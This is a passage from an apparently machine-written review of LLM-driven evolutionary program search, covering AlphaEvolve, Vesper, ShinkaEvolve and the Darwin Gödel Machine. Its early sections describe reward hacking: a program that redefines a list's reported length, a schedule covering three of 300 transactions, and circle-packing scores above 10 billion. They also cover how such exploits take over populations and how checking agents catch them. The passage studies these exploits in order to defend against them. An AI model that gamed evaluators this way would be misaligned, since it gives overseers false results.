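In one case, a program defined its own type of list and changed how that list reports its length. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but a Python program can define a new list type, including the code that reports its length. If the evaluator calls that code to count items, a list of ten items can count as a million. Random mutation would need a long series of lucky changes to produce this trick, while a language model can write it in one edit.

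Before each run, a separate AI agent checked the setup for known kinds of loophole. Bäuerle and colleagues found this check effective against common loopholes, but new hacks still emerged during the runs. The mathematicians often ran a short trial, closed the loopholes it exposed and started again. The study draws on interviews, messages and logs. It doesn't report how often hacking occurred or compare experiments with and without secondary metrics.

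The mathematicians used secondary scores to guide the search and to rule out false results. One problem asked for a construction with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. The number of hyperplanes rarely changed, so f gave the search almost no direction. One mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit to constructions that missed some edges, with a penalty large enough that complete constructions would still score highest. The mathematician pointed out that a 99% complete construction can be very different from a complete one, in which case partial credit would mislead the search. Participants also used cross-check metrics, such as the number of violated constraints, to reject invalid constructions that scored well.

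### How one false score takes over a population

A false score does more damage in an evolving population than among independent attempts, because the search bases further attempts on the program that received it. For example, Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, divides its programs among five populations of at most five each. In 70% of cycles, it picks the parent from the top fifth of a population, which is one program when the population is full. If that program is a hack, it becomes the parent at least 70% of the time, and offspring that inherit the hack can push out the legitimate programs. Vesper also regularly copies the top scorers to neighbouring populations.

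*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* documents a takeover of this kind. On a task of scheduling 300 transactions, one program scored very high by scheduling only three. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, as did more than a third of all candidates.

Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with an exploit as their best program, but picking the best result from many runs makes even a rare exploit likely to be chosen. One evolutionary method appeared to score 5.06 times as high as independent sampling. Counting only programs that scheduled every transaction reduced the ratio to 1.02.

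Vesper's developers tested their hack-checking agent on circle packing, where a program has to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each figure is the better of two runs:

| Model | Access to records of past attempts | With checking | Without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
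| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The last column leaves out scores above 3, which no valid packing can reach because the circles' total area limits the sum of their radii to about 2.88. Without this rule, the stronger model's winning programs would have been hacks with scores above 10 billion.

The paper's figures do not support its conclusion that checking helped the stronger model. Checking tied in one comparison and did worse in the other three, although with two runs per condition these differences could be chance. With the stronger model, Vesper could match the best human result, 2.634, after about a tenth of its token budget, so a later takeover may have had little progress left to disrupt.

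Discarding impossible scores after the run was therefore enough here. This works only if the designer knows the limit on possible scores, and it would miss a hack that reported a possible score, such as 2.7. Checking agents may be more useful on tasks without a known limit, but this experiment does not test that. The agent flagged 8% to 17% of the stronger model's programs and none of the weaker model's, so the need for checking may grow as models improve.

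### Novelty filters and archives

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) tested a filter that rejects near-copies before the search evaluates them. An embedding model converts each new program's code into a list of numbers, and the filter compares this list with those of existing programs. It rejects the new program if any similarity score exceeds 0.95. On circle packing, the filter improved the search substantially. Adding a language model to judge whether a program was really new helped only marginally more.

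The filter measures the novelty of a program's code rather than its behaviour. Two programs with very different code can produce the same packing, and changing one number in a long program can transform its behaviour. The filter's benefit probably comes from saving evaluations rather than from exploring new behaviours as novelty search does.

Lange and colleagues also favour parents with few offspring. They choose each program with a probability proportional to

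weight = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(f − median f))) × 1/(1 + number of offspring)

where λ sets how strongly the score counts. A program with the median score and no offspring has a weight of 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. One far above the median with four offspring has a weight of about 1 × 1/5, or 0.2, so the search picks the average program 2.5 times as often. This rule did better than always choosing the best program, which improved quickly at first and then stalled. The gain could come from counting offspring or just from choosing parents less greedily.

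Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used a similar rule to evolve coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. Each agent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, and an archive stores every agent that can still edit code. The researchers measured the share of tasks solved on two programming benchmarks after 80 iterations:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
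|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest agent always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive is a weak baseline because it has to build on its latest agent even when an earlier one was better. A version that always builds on the best agent is a fairer comparison, and the full system still beat it by 10 and 8 percentage points. Two ancestors of the full system's best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so the archive did preserve stepping stones.

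On Polyglot, the 8-point lead amounts to only four of 50 tasks. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result seems stable. The paper gives a single figure for each alternative, so their variation is unknown.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) tested the effect of starting a search with several directions instead of one. Starting with only one lowered the average score over three runs by 7.7% on a signal-processing task, but made little difference on circle packing. The signal-processing programs had to handle a whole family of signals, so variety may have helped more there than in a search for one fixed arrangement of circles.

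### Comparing searches at equal token cost

Researchers often give competing methods the same number of candidate programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, a paper from IBM Research, argues for giving them the same number of tokens instead, because evolutionary prompts include earlier programs and their scores, which makes them long. In 600 runs covering five tasks and three evolutionary methods, each evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal tokens, independent sampling gets about six attempts for every evolved candidate.

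On this basis, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method and fell slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. The goal of that problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

Comparing the methods by tokens rather than by number of candidates made less difference than the paper's argument suggests. With exploits removed, evolution's average lead was 9% at equal numbers of candidates and 7% at equal tokens. The transaction-scheduling exploit distorted the results far more.

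A lead of 5% can also be valuable. In circle packing, AlphaEvolve raised the record sum from 2.634 to 2.6358, a gain of less than 0.1%. Evolution's lead also depends on the model, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it averaged 30% on three of the tasks at equal tokens. The main comparison covers only about the first fifth of the computation in the evolutionary runs, because the independent samples ran out at that point, when the evolutionary runs were still improving.

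Every secondary score included in the prompt uses tokens. Lin and colleagues gave both of their methods 100 iterations rather than equal tokens, so their comparison does not account for the longer prompts. Vesper's runs each had a fixed budget of 40 million tokens. Letting agents look up the scores and histories of past attempts brought no clear benefit at that budget, perhaps because the tokens spent on reading left fewer for writing new programs.
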